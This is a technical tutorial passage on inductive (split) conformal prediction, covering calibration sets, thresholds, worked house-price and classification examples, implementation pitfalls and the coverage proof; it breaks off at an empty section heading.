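# Inductive conformal prediction: calibrating a trained model's prediction sets on held-out data

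## What inductive conformal prediction is for

Inductive conformal prediction turns a trained model's single answers into sets of answers with a known error rate. A user fits any model on one part of the data, measures its errors on a held-out part, and uses those errors to decide how wide the sets must be. Statisticians mostly call this method split conformal prediction. If the held-out and new examples are exchangeable, which roughly means that their order carries no information, the set for a new example contains the right answer with at least the probability the user chose. This holds even for a poor model, though its sets will be wide.

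### From a bare prediction to a prediction set

A model that estimates house prices might output 240,000 dollars for a house, given its size, age and neighbourhood. A bank that lends against the house needs to know how far below that the sale price could plausibly fall, whether to 230,000 or to 150,000, and it can't work this out from the estimate alone. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002), which introduced the method, calls such an output a "bare prediction".

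Users had two main ways to supplement a bare prediction, both with serious weaknesses. One is a bound from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory, which limits a model's error rate with high probability. These bounds are often too loose to be useful. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) reports that some of the tightest exceed 1 even for relatively clean data, which makes them uninformative because no probability can be greater than 1. The other is a Bayesian model, which gives a full probability distribution for the answer but depends on its assumptions being right. Gammerman and Vovk tested this dependence on data simulated from a linear model, using a Bayesian predictor that assumed the model's weights were 1% of their true size. Its 90% prediction sets contained the true answer only about 15% of the time. A conformal predictor with the same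 wrong assumption kept its error rate but produced wider intervals.

Some vocabulary is needed before going further. An *example* is a pair $(X, Y)$, where the *object* $X$ is the known input (the description of the house) and the *label* $Y$ is the value to be predicted (its price). In regression the label is a real number, and in classification it is one of a finite list of classes. A *prediction set* $C(X)$ is a set of labels that the predictor offers for the object $X$, and the predictor makes an error when the true label lies outside it. The user fixes the *error rate* $\alpha$, the permitted probability of an error, in advance. With $n$ held-out examples numbered 1 to $n$ and a new example numbered $n+1$, the requirement is

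$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha .$$

The probability on the left is the *marginal coverage*. "Marginal" means that it is averaged over possible sets of held-out examples as well as possible new examples.

A medical case from Gammerman and Vovk shows how the prediction set grows as $\alpha$ is lowered to reduce misses. The patient has acute abdominal pain, with nine possible diagnoses. At $\alpha = 0.10$ the set contains only dyspepsia, the true diagnosis. At $\alpha = 0.05$ it also contains cholecystitis (inflammation of the gallbladder). At $\alpha = 0.01$ it contains five diagnoses, including appendicitis.

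A set that contains every possible label always covers the true one, so the size of the sets matters too. *Efficiency* means having small sets, which are narrow intervals in regression and short lists of labels in classification. Conformal methods provide coverage automatically with any model, so nearly all the skill in applying them goes into improving efficiency, mostly by finding a better model.

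### Why errors on the training data are a poor guide

The obvious way to get a margin of error, using the model's errors on its own training data, can give a margin that is much too small. This method computes the absolute residual $|Y_i - \hat f(X_i)|$ of the fitted model $\hat f$ on every training example, finds the value that 90% of these residuals do not exceed, and puts that margin on both sides of each new prediction. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016) warns that the resulting intervals can "grossly undercover", meaning that they contain the true value far less often than intended. The intervals are approximately right when the sample is large and the model is close to the truth, but users who need a margin of error can rarely tell whether these conditions hold.

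But fitting a model means choosing its parameters to make its residuals on the training data small. The fit picks up some of the noise in the training labels, and new labels have different noise.

The effect can be large in ordinary least-squares regression. Suppose the linear model is correct, with $p$ coefficients, $m$ training examples and noise of variance $s^2$. The expected squared error, averaged over the training examples, is $s^2(1 - p/m)$. For fresh labels of the same objects, it is $s^2(1 + p/m)$. With 50 coefficients and 100 examples, the expected squared error is half the noise variance on the training labels and one and a half times the noise variance on fresh labels. If the noise is Gaussian and every object has the same influence on the fit, a margin wide enough for 90% of the training residuals covers only about 66% of the new errors. The problem is worse for a nearest-neighbour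 model, which predicts the label of the closest training object. If no two training objects coincide, each is its own closest neighbour, so every training residual is zero and the intervals have zero width.

Holding examples back removes this bias. The user fits the model on $m$ examples, the *proper training set*, and keeps another $n$ examples, the *calibration set*, out of the fitting. Because the model was not fitted to the noise in the calibration labels, its errors on them have the same distribution as its errors on new examples. The nearest-neighbour model is no better than before, but its calibration residuals are well above zero, so its intervals are wider.

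The calibration examples must play no part in fitting the model or in any other decision about it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) includes an exercise in which a user has two trained models and keeps whichever has the lower error on the calibration set. This choice voids the guarantee because it favours a model whose calibration errors happened to be low.

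### Exchangeable and i.i.d. data

The claim that calibration errors and new errors have the same distribution rests on an assumption about the data. Write $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ for the $i$-th example. The usual assumption in machine learning is that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.): all of them come from one distribution $P$, and knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. In symbols, for any sets $A_1, \dots, A_N$ of possible examples,

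$$\mathbb{P}(Z_1 \in A_1, \dots, Z_N \in A_N) = P(A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_N).$$

Nobody has to know $P$ or assume anything about its shape. Even so, marginal coverage requires less than this. It is enough that the examples are *exchangeable*, which means that every reordering of them has the same joint distribution:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_N) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(N)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \pi \text{ of } 1, \dots, N,$$

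where the sign in the middle denotes equality in distribution.

Cards dealt one at a time from a well-shuffled deck are the standard example of draws that are exchangeable but not i.i.d. They are exchangeable because every order of the 52 cards is equally likely, so the first card and the last each have a 1/13 probability of being an ace. They are not independent, because if the first card is an ace, the probability that the second is one falls to 3/51, or 1/17. The draws would be i.i.d. if the dealer put each card back and reshuffled before drawing the next.

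I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, because the product in the i.i.d. formula does not depend on the order of its factors when all the $Z_i$ share one distribution. Exchangeable data need not be i.i.d., as dealing from a deck shows. Angelopoulos and colleagues give another example, two binary variables that take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. Swapping the variables does not change their joint distribution, but they are more likely to differ than to match, so they are not independent. Tossing a fair coin to choose between dealing the cards 0 and 1 in random order and making two independent fair draws produces such a pair. A mixture of exchangeable distributions is always exchangeable.

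The difference between exchangeable and i.i.d. data matters in practice because shuffling a data set guarantees only exchangeability, the weaker property. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, noted this about a collection of 4,601 emails, which he randomly permuted before dividing it into training, calibration and test parts. Exchangeability is enough for marginal coverage on the test part, but stronger claims about how one particular predictor will perform in the long run generally need i.i.d. data.

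Shuffling the existing examples also does not make them exchangeable with future ones. If house prices rise every year, last year's sales are not exchangeable with next year's, whatever order the records are in. The proper training set is less constrained, because the coverage guarantee only requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable with each other once the proper training set is fixed. A bank could train its price model on sales in one city and calibrate it on sales in another, and the coverage would hold for new sales in the second city, though the intervals would probably be wide.

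### Batch and online mode

Much of the early theory of conformal prediction assumes *online mode*. The predictor takes an object, outputs a prediction set, receives the true label, adds the example to its data and moves on to the next object. Gammerman and Vovk state that in this setting, for i.i.d. data with ties between examples broken at random, errors at successive steps are independent and each has probability exactly $\alpha$. The share of errors therefore settles at $\alpha$ over a long run.

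In *batch mode* the predictor learns once from a fixed data set and then handles many new objects without updating. Vovk describes online mode as "much less popular" in applications, and Gammerman and Vovk give an example that shows why. A mail-sorting centre uses an online algorithm to read postal codes, and a person supplies the true code after each prediction. If the person reads every envelope anyway, the algorithm is pointless. Labels usually cost money or arrive late, and many never arrive.

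In the online setting, if labels come back only at steps $t_1 < t_2 < \cdots$, the frequency of errors still converges to $\alpha$ in probability if and only if the ratio $t_k / t_{k-1}$ tends to 1. A label for every tenth envelope meets that condition. Batch mode is the extreme case, in which no labels arrive after the training data. Each prediction still has the marginal guarantee, but the errors are no longer independent, because all the predictions depend on the same stored examples. Gammerman and Vovk ran a conformal predictor in batch mode on handwritten digits, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing, and found that the error counts still approximately matched the chosen rates.

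Inductive conformal prediction suits batch mode particularly well. Fitting the model takes the most computation but happens only once, and each new object then needs little more than one run of the model.

### Where the method and its names come from

Inductive conformal prediction builds on the *tolerance region*, a region computed from a sample to contain a stated share of the population. Proschan, in a report for the US National Bureau of Standards, distinguishes regions that contain this share on average over repeated samples from regions that contain at least this share in most samples. For the first kind, he works through a result that Samuel Wilks published in 1941. In the simplest case, the data are labels without objects, such as 100 exchangeable numbers with no ties. The first 99 cut the line into 100 gaps, and the last number is equally likely to fall into any of them. Ninety-eight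 of the gaps lie between the smallest and the largest of the 99, so that range contains the last number with probability 98%. Vovk points out that inductive conformal prediction applies Wilks's idea to a model's errors on the calibration set instead of the raw labels. Papadopoulos and colleagues also describe their work as essentially finding tolerance regions, but add that traditional statistics had not considered, in this context, the high-dimensional problems typical of machine learning.

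The machine-learning line began at Royal Holloway, University of London. In his inaugural lecture there in 1996, Gammerman called transductive learning a "very promising development" (*Machine learning*, 2025). Two years later, Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik published a method in *Learning by Transduction* that attached a measure of confidence to the classifications of a support vector machine, a popular classifier at the time. They defined transduction as inference "from particular to particular", which goes straight from the old examples to the new one without stating a general rule first.

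This method grew into what is now called *full conformal prediction*, which adds the new object to the data with one candidate label at a time, refits the model, and keeps the label if the new example does not look unusual compared with the others. It sets no data aside, but it must refit the model for every candidate label of every new object.

Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed the inductive version in 2002, under the name Inductive Confidence Machine, to reduce computation. Vapnik had originally hoped that transduction would make learning algorithms faster, but Papadopoulos and colleagues observed that it had made confident prediction slower, because all computations had to start from scratch for every test example. Their method is called inductive because it fits a model on the proper training set and then applies that model as a general rule to each new object. They accepted some loss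 in prediction quality to reduce computation greatly.

The Inductive Confidence Machine was later renamed the inductive conformal predictor. The project page that Vovk maintained, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, still uses the name Transductive Confidence Machines for the original algorithms, with a note that the newer site calls them conformal predictors. In statistics, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) credits Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with popularising conformal prediction in the United States. As part of that work, Lei and colleagues used the name "split conformal prediction", which refers to the splitting of the sample, and noted that similar ideas already existed under the inductive name. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*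 (2019) treats the two names as referring to the same algorithm.

Terminology for the score also varies. A *nonconformity score* is a number that measures how badly a label fits an object according to the trained model. The 2002 paper calls it a "strangeness measure" and uses the absolute residual as the basic example. Vovk's 2012 paper uses conformity scores instead, where a large value means a good fit.

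## Producing prediction sets step by step

Once the model is trained and the nonconformity score is chosen, inductive conformal prediction only requires sorting the calibration scores and comparing the score of each possible label for a new object with them. The prediction set contains every label whose score is not unusually large compared with the calibration scores.

### The procedure

1. Split the labelled examples at random into a proper training set of $m$ examples and a calibration set of $n$ examples.
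2. Fit the model on the proper training set, and use it to define a score $s(x, y)$ for every object $x$ and label $y$.
3. Compute the score $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$ of each calibration example, using its true label.
4. Sort these scores from smallest to largest: $S_{(1)} \le S_{(2)} \le \dots \le S_{(n)}$.
5. Compute $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The threshold $\hat q$ is $S_{(k)}$, or infinity if $k$ exceeds $n$.
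6. For a new object $X_{n+1}$, return every label that scores at most the threshold:

$$C(X_{n+1}) = \{\, y : s(X_{n+1}, y) \le \hat q \,\}.$$

The user does the first five steps once and repeats only the last for each new object. Someone who already has a trained model can start at step 3 with $n$ fresh labelled examples. The formula for $k$ contains $n+1$ instead of $n$ because the new example's score must be counted with the calibration scores.

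Software packages differ more in terminology than in procedure. The *Conformal Prediction* page in the documentation for MAPIE, a widely used Python package, calls steps 3 to 5 "conformalization".

### A regression example

The simplest score for regression is the absolute residual, $s(x, y) = |y - \hat f(x)|$. There is no need to test every real number as a candidate label, because the labels within $\hat q$ of the prediction form the interval

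$$C(x) = [\hat f(x) - \hat q,\ \hat f(x) + \hat q].$$

Suppose a model predicts house prices in units of 10,000 dollars, and its absolute errors on nine calibration houses, already sorted, are

0.4, 0.7, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.6, 5.0.

For 80% coverage, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = \lceil 0.8 \times 10 \rceil = 8$. The eighth smallest error is 3.6, so $\hat q = 3.6$. If the model predicts 21.0 for a new house, the prediction set is [17.4, 24.6], or 174,000 to 246,000 dollars. For 90% coverage, $k = 9$ and $\hat q = 5.0$, so the interval widens to [16.0, 26.0].

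With so few calibration examples, many error rates give the same interval. Every $\alpha$ from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.2 gives $k = 9$, so a user who asks for 85% coverage gets the 90% interval. The interval can change only at multiples of $1/(n+1)$, which Papadopoulos and colleagues called "attainable" rates. A rate between two of these gives the same interval as the lower one.

The residual score gives every new object an interval of the same width, twice the threshold. In a sample run from the documentation of predictset, an R package, 250 calibration examples gave a threshold of 1.876 at 90% coverage, and the median interval width over 100 new objects was 3.75. A constant width is easy to explain to users, but it works poorly when some objects are much harder to predict than others.

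### The smallest usable calibration set

If the user of the house-price model asks for 95% coverage, $k = \lceil 0.95 \times 10 \rceil = 10$, but there are only nine errors. The threshold is then infinite, and the prediction set is the whole real line. In classification, the set would contain every class. Such a set is correct but useless, because nine errors are too few to estimate how large the worst 5% of errors might be.

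A finite threshold requires $k \le n$. Because $n$ is a whole number, rounding up makes no difference to this condition, which becomes

$$(1-\alpha)(n+1) \le n \iff 1-\alpha \le \alpha n \iff n \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

The minimum is therefore 9 calibration examples for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) calls a pair $(n, \alpha)$ that meets this condition "feasible".

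A feasible pair may still give poor intervals. At the minimum calibration size, $k = n$ and the threshold is the largest calibration score, so one badly predicted example determines the width of every interval. Papadopoulos and colleagues used 99 calibration examples, the minimum for 99% coverage, when they tested the method on Boston house prices, which ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars. For one of their three models, the median interval width rose from 13,500 dollars at 95% coverage to 29,400 at 99%. For the other two, widths rose much less, from about 12,000 to 13,000 dollars at 95% to about 15,000 to 16,000 at 99%.

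Users normally hold back far more than the minimum, and MAPIE's guidance is to use at least 200 calibration examples. A check in its code raises an error, instead of returning an infinite interval, when $n$ is smaller than $1/\alpha$. The check is slightly too strict, because it rejects nine examples at 90% coverage even though that is enough.

### A classification example

Most classifiers output an estimated probability $\hat p(y \mid x)$ for each class. The usual score is one minus this probability,

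$$s(x, y) = 1 - \hat p(y \mid x),$$

which is close to 0 for a label the model favours and close to 1 for a label it almost rules out. A label scores at most $\hat q$ exactly when its probability is at least $1 - \hat q$, so the prediction set contains every sufficiently probable class.

Suppose a classifier with three classes, A, B and C, gives these sorted scores on nine calibration examples:

0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.27, 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.90.

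The smallest score belongs to an example whose true class got a probability of 0.95, and the largest to one whose true class got 0.10. At $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is again 8 and the threshold is 0.62, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.38 to be included in the set. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.90 and a probability of 0.10 is enough. Three new objects get the following sets.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Set at α = 0.2 | Set at α = 0.1 |
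|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | A | A |
| 0.50, 0.41, 0.09 | A, B | A, B |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | none | A, B, C |

The prediction sets in the first two rows are what a user would hope for, with one label where the model's confidence is high and two where it is lower. The third row looks odd because the 80% set is empty even though the model's confidence is lowest for this object.

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, proved that if the probabilities are the true ones, keeping all labels above a common cut-off gives the smallest average set size for a required overall coverage. Each label added to a set increases its size by one and adds the label's probability to coverage, so including the most probable labels first achieves the required coverage with the fewest labels. Adding B to the second object's set gains 0.41, while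 adding A to the third object's set gains only 0.35. This is why the threshold leaves the third object with an empty set at 80% coverage. Favouring easy objects in this way makes coverage uneven between easy and hard ones, and researchers have designed other scores to reduce this.

### Empty sets

An empty set cannot contain the true label, so it always counts as an error. The coverage guarantee still holds because the permitted error rate $\alpha$ includes these errors.

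Empty sets never occur with the residual score, since the model's prediction has a residual of zero and is always in the interval. With the one-minus-probability score, they can occur only if the threshold $\hat q$ is below $1 - 1/K$, because the most probable of $K$ classes has a probability of at least $1/K$. With three classes, $\hat q$ must be below 0.667. Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to a high permitted error rate, well-separated classes, and objects that fit none of the classes. In their simulated example with three classes, a region of empty sets appeared at an error rate of 20%, shrank at 10% and disappeared at 5%. They note that empty sets can mean the user could have requested higher coverage.

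Many users read an empty set as a warning that the object is unlike anything in the training data. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) count a two-class predictor as making a prediction only when its set contains exactly one label. They call an empty set a "novelty rejection" and a two-label set an "ambiguity rejection". In drug discovery, *Missed opportunities in large scale comparison of QSAR and conformal prediction methods* (2020) endorses the view that a compound with an empty set is too different from the molecules used to build the model for the model to apply to it.

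Whether this reading is right depends on the score. When the score is one minus the class's predicted probability, an empty set means only that no class is probable enough, and the near-tie in the table could easily come from a familiar object on the border between three classes. A classifier can also assign a class a probability of 0.97 for an object unlike any it was trained on, and the set then contains one label, with no sign that the object is unfamiliar. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) uses a score better suited to recognizing unfamiliar objects, based on how probable the object is within each class. With this score, an object far from every class gets an empty set, and one typical of several classes gets a large set.

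Users who must have an answer can fill the empty sets. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in images, adds the most probable label to each empty set. The guarantee still holds because adding a label cannot remove the true one. However, the near-tie becomes the single label A, which looks as certain as the set in the first row of the table. Sadinle and colleagues also describe this method, but where finding ambiguous objects matters, they recommend gradually lowering the cut-offs until no set is empty, so that an ambiguous object can receive several labels.

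Empty sets also affect how far a user can trust the sets with one label. With two classes, a two-label set is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so all other errors fall on the single-label sets. Since the overall probability of an error is at most $\alpha$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{error} \mid \text{one label}) \le \frac{\alpha - \mathbb{P}(\text{empty})}{\mathbb{P}(\text{one label})}.$$

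*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes an extreme case in which the error rate is 20% and 20% of the sets are empty. The empty sets account for all the expected errors, so most of the other predictions are probably right. More often, few sets are empty, and single-label sets are wrong more often than $\alpha$ suggests. *Getting Started*, the guide to another Python package, crepes, has an example that classifies chemicals into two classes at 99% coverage. Only 0.76% of the sets miss the true class, but none are empty and only 36.7% have one label, so about 2.1% of the single-label sets are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues warn that several earlier papers used incorrect formulas for the error rate of single-label sets. Even the formula closest to correct is only approximate for a predictor calibrated once, and it needs a large calibration set to be accurate.

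### The same sets from p-values

Papadopoulos and colleagues originally defined the method without a threshold. They gave each candidate label $y$ a *p-value*, the share of scores at least as large as the candidate's own:

$$p(y) = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i \le n : S_i \ge s(X_{n+1}, y) \,\}}{n+1}.$$

The symbol # means "the number of", and the 1 in the numerator counts the candidate's own score. A small p-value means that few calibration examples fit the model as badly as the new object would with this label. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds $\alpha$.

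On the house-price example, with a prediction of 21.0 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the p-values of four candidate prices are as follows.

| Candidate price | Score | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.0 | 1.0 | 7 | 0.8 | yes |
| 24.6 | 3.6 | 2 | 0.3 | yes |
| 24.7 | 3.7 | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| 27.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The set ends at 24.6, just as it did with the threshold. The agreement is general. Subtracting the share of smaller scores from 1 gives the same p-value,

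$$p(y) = 1 - \frac{\#\{\, i \le n : S_i < s(X_{n+1}, y) \,\}}{n+1},$$

so $p(y) \le \alpha$ exactly when at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ calibration scores are smaller than the candidate's. A count is a whole number, so this means at least $k$ of them. And at least $k$ calibration scores are smaller than the candidate's exactly when the $k$-th smallest is, which is the condition for the threshold rule to leave the label out.

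The minimum calibration size also applies when using p-values, because no p-value can be lower than $1/(n+1)$. With nine examples this bound is 0.1, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ every price has a p-value above $\alpha$ and the set is again the whole line.

For regression, the threshold is more convenient because it gives the interval directly. P-values are useful in classification, where the user can compute one for each class and then find the prediction set for any error rate. The three classes in the second row of the classification table have p-values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Two summaries of such a list are common. *Credibility* is the largest p-value, and the set is empty at any $\alpha$ equal to or above it. *Confidence* is one minus the second-largest p-value. The first object in that table has p-values of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, so its credibility is 1.0 and its confidence is 0.9. The near-tie has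 a credibility of only 0.2, a sign that even its best label fits worse than most true labels did in calibration.

Some software offers a *smoothed* p-value, which handles tied scores randomly so that the error probability is exactly $\alpha$ instead of at most $\alpha$. crepes provides both versions. With smoothing, the same object can get different prediction sets on different runs.

### Intervals whose width varies

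Coverage holds for any score, but the score determines the shape of the sets, and Angelopoulos and colleagues call it the most important choice in applying the method. In one of their exercises, the intervals must reach twice as far above the prediction as below it, which can be achieved by halving the residual whenever the label lies above the prediction. In another, the score is the smaller of two models' residuals, so the set contains every value close to either prediction and may be two separate intervals.

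The most common refinement for regression divides the residual by a predicted error size $\hat\sigma(x)$, which must be positive:

$$s(x, y) = \frac{|y - \hat f(x)|}{\hat\sigma(x)}, \qquad C(x) = [\hat f(x) - \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x),\ \hat f(x) + \hat q\,\hat\sigma(x)].$$

The threshold $\hat q$ is now a multiple of the predicted error size instead of a distance. If $\hat q = 1.5$, an object with a predicted error size of 2.0 gets an interval of ±3.0 around its prediction, and one with 0.5 gets ±0.75.

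Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced this score along with the plain residual. They trained a second model to predict the logarithm of the absolute residual and took the exponential of its output, so the result was always positive. The gains depended on the data. On simulated bank queues, where the label was the share of customers turned away, the median width at 95% coverage fell from 0.39 to 0.28. On the Boston house prices, their best model's median width fell only from $12,200 to $11,700 at 95% and rose slightly at 90%.

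A median can hide how much individual intervals change. The crepes guide applies both scores to house sales data at 95% coverage. With the plain residual, every interval extends about 241,000 dollars on either side of the prediction. A house predicted at about 200,000 dollars gets an interval from below zero to 441,000, and one predicted at 2.54 million gets 2.30 to 2.78 million. The package can cut the first interval off at zero without losing coverage, because prices are never negative. The guide then estimates each house's difficulty from how much prices vary among the 25 most similar houses in the proper training set. The cheaper house's interval narrows to 125,000 to 276,000 dollars, and the expensive one's widens to 1.77 to 3.32 million.

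These widths are only as informative as the error-size model. The crepes guide warns that if the difficulty estimates are completely random, overall coverage still holds, but the narrow intervals "may give a false impression" of accuracy. It also warns that some scaled intervals can be several times larger than any error seen so far.

The error-size model, like the main model, must be fitted without the calibration examples. If a user fits it so closely to the calibration residuals that it reproduces each of them, every calibration score is exactly 1. The threshold is then also 1, however badly the model predicts the size of new errors.

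Fitting the difficulty model on the proper training set keeps the guarantee, but the main model's residuals there are too small, and some may be zero, which has no logarithm. It is better to use residuals from a part of the proper training set that the user kept out of fitting the main model. The crepes guide bases its estimate on the neighbours' prices instead of the model's residuals, and adds a small constant to keep the estimate above zero.

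### Pseudocode and common slips

The whole method fits in a few lines, with list positions counted from 1:

```
split the labelled data at random into train and calib
fit the model on train, and build score(x, y) from it
n = number of examples in calib
S = sort( score(x, y) for each (x, y) in calib )
k = ceil( (1 - alpha) * (n + 1) )
q = S[k] if k <= n, otherwise infinity

for each new object x:
    output all labels y with score(x, y) <= q
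```

A common mistake is to leave out the +1 and use $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)n \rceil$. With the nine house-price errors and $\alpha = 0.05$, this gives $k = 9$ instead of 10, so the user reports [16.0, 26.0] as a 95% interval when nine errors can guarantee only 90% coverage. With ten calibration examples and $\alpha = 0.2$, the user picks the eighth smallest score instead of the ninth. If no scores are equal, coverage is then 8/11, or about 73%, instead of the intended 80%. The shortfall is never more than $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$, so the mistake hardly matters with thousands of examples.

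Quantile functions in standard software cause a less visible error. Many descriptions, including DEEL's *Theory overview*, the documentation of another conformal prediction package, define the threshold as the quantile of the calibration scores at level $(1-\alpha)(1+1/n)$. This is the $k$-th smallest score, provided the quantile is always one of the scores. But the documentation of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, lists nine main methods for computing a quantile, and the default interpolates between neighbouring scores. For the nine calibration errors, the default method at level 0.8 gives 3.18 instead of 3.6, which makes the interval too narrow. Correcting the level does not always fix this. At $\alpha = 0.15$ the threshold should be 5.0, but the default method at the corrected level gives about 4.38.

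NumPy's "higher" option returns the larger of the two neighbouring scores instead of interpolating, and both MAPIE and the sample code in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* use it. This option is safe, but it can return the score just above the one needed. For the nine errors at $\alpha = 0.2$, it returns 5.0 instead of 3.6, which widens the interval from [17.4, 24.6] to [16.0, 26.0]. With hundreds of calibration examples, the difference is usually negligible because neighbouring scores are so close. With a small calibration set, it is better to sort the scores and take the $k$-th directly, as in the pseudocode.

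## Why the coverage guarantee holds

The prediction set contains the true label exactly when the new example's score, computed with that label, is at most the threshold. Coverage therefore depends on where this score ranks among $n+1$ scores, the $n$ calibration scores and itself. If it is equally likely to take any rank, we can find the probability that it is at or below the threshold by counting ranks. The conditions for this argument are easy to break by accident.

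### The theorem

Here $D$ is the proper training set, $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ are the examples, and $S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$ is the score of the new example with its true label. As before, $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$.

Suppose that the user builds the score $s$ from $D$ alone, and that $Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}$ are exchangeable given $D$. Then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\ge\; \frac{k}{n+1} \;\ge\; 1-\alpha .$$

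If the $n+1$ scores are also distinct with probability 1, the first inequality becomes an equality, and coverage is less than $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$.

### The proof

We first hold the proper training set fixed. The score $s$ is then a fixed function, chosen without seeing the calibration data, and the rest of the argument holds however the user arrived at it.

Exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores, because the same function produces every score. If two examples swap places, their scores swap places too. For any permutation $\pi$ of $1, \dots, n+1$,

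$$\big(S_{\pi(1)}, \dots, S_{\pi(n+1)}\big) = \big(s(Z_{\pi(1)}), \dots, s(Z_{\pi(n+1)})\big) \overset{d}{=} \big(s(Z_1), \dots, s(Z_{n+1})\big) = \big(S_1, \dots, S_{n+1}\big).$$

Now rank all $n+1$ scores from smallest to largest, drawing lots between equal ones, and let $R$ be the rank of the new score. By exchangeability, every example has the same probability of holding a given rank $r$. Exactly one example holds it, so these $n+1$ equal probabilities sum to 1, and

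$$\mathbb{P}(R = r) = \frac{1}{n+1} \quad \text{for } r = 1, \dots, n+1.$$

It remains to connect the rank with the threshold, which needs a little care because $R$ is a place among $n+1$ scores and the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of only $n$. If $R \le k$, at most $k-1$ calibration scores are smaller than the new one. The $k$-th smallest calibration score is then at least as large as the new score, so the new score is at or below the threshold. (If $k = n+1$, the threshold is infinite and this is true automatically.) Therefore

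$$\mathbb{P}(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) \ge \mathbb{P}(R \le k) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where the last step holds because $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up. The bound is the same for every fixed $D$, so it also holds on average over $D$. Without ties, $R > k$ means that at least $k$ calibration scores are smaller than the new one, so the new score is above the threshold. In that case $R \le k$ and coverage are the same event, which gives the equality.

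### Five houses

Suppose a price model's absolute errors on five houses, in units of 10,000 dollars, are 0.7, 1.3, 1.8, 2.9 and 5.0. Four of the houses are for calibration and one is new, but we don't know which one is new. With $n = 4$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, $k = \lceil 0.8 \times 5 \rceil = 4$, so the threshold is the largest of the four calibration scores.

| Error on the new house | Errors on the calibration houses | Threshold | Covered? |
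|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.3, 1.8, 2.9, 5.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| 1.3 | 0.7, 1.8, 2.9, 5.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| 1.8 | 0.7, 1.3, 2.9, 5.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| 2.9 | 0.7, 1.3, 1.8, 5.0 | 5.0 | yes |
| 5.0 | 0.7, 1.3, 1.8, 2.9 | 2.9 | no |

Exchangeability makes the five rows equally likely, so coverage is 4/5. Any other five distinct errors would give different thresholds, but the prediction set would still contain the true value in the same four of the five rows.

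The original proof by Papadopoulos and colleagues has this form. They imagine randomly drawing the calibration examples and the new one as an unordered collection, then picking one of the $(n+1)!$ orderings at random. The second step is enough to prove the bound, whatever collection was drawn. Barber and Tibshirani (2025) generalize this approach in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*. They reveal part of the information about the data, then work with the distribution of the data given that part. Here, the list of five errors is revealed, but not which house each error belongs to.

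### Counting the new example as a miss

Angelopoulos and colleagues give several other proofs, and one of them explains the $n+1$ particularly well. A natural way to choose a threshold $\lambda$ would be to take the smallest value that at most a share $\alpha$ of the calibration scores exceed. That is slightly too optimistic, because the calibration scores are only a sample. The conformal threshold is instead the smallest $\lambda$ for which

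$$\frac{\#\{\, i \le n : S_i > \lambda \,\} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

The user counts the new example as a miss before seeing its label. With four calibration houses and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is the only miss allowed among the five houses, so the threshold must cover all four calibration houses.

Coverage can then be proved without ranking the scores. Let $\lambda^*$ be the threshold the user would choose if all $n+1$ scores were known, defined as the smallest value that at most a share $\alpha$ of them exceed. It can't be larger than $\hat q$, because $\hat q$ is chosen as if the new score exceeded the threshold. Since $\lambda^*$ does not depend on the order of the scores, each score has the same probability of exceeding it. This probability equals the expected share of scores above $\lambda^*$, which is at most $\alpha$. The new score therefore exceeds $\hat q$ with probability at most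 $\alpha$, whether or not there are ties.

### How far coverage can exceed the target

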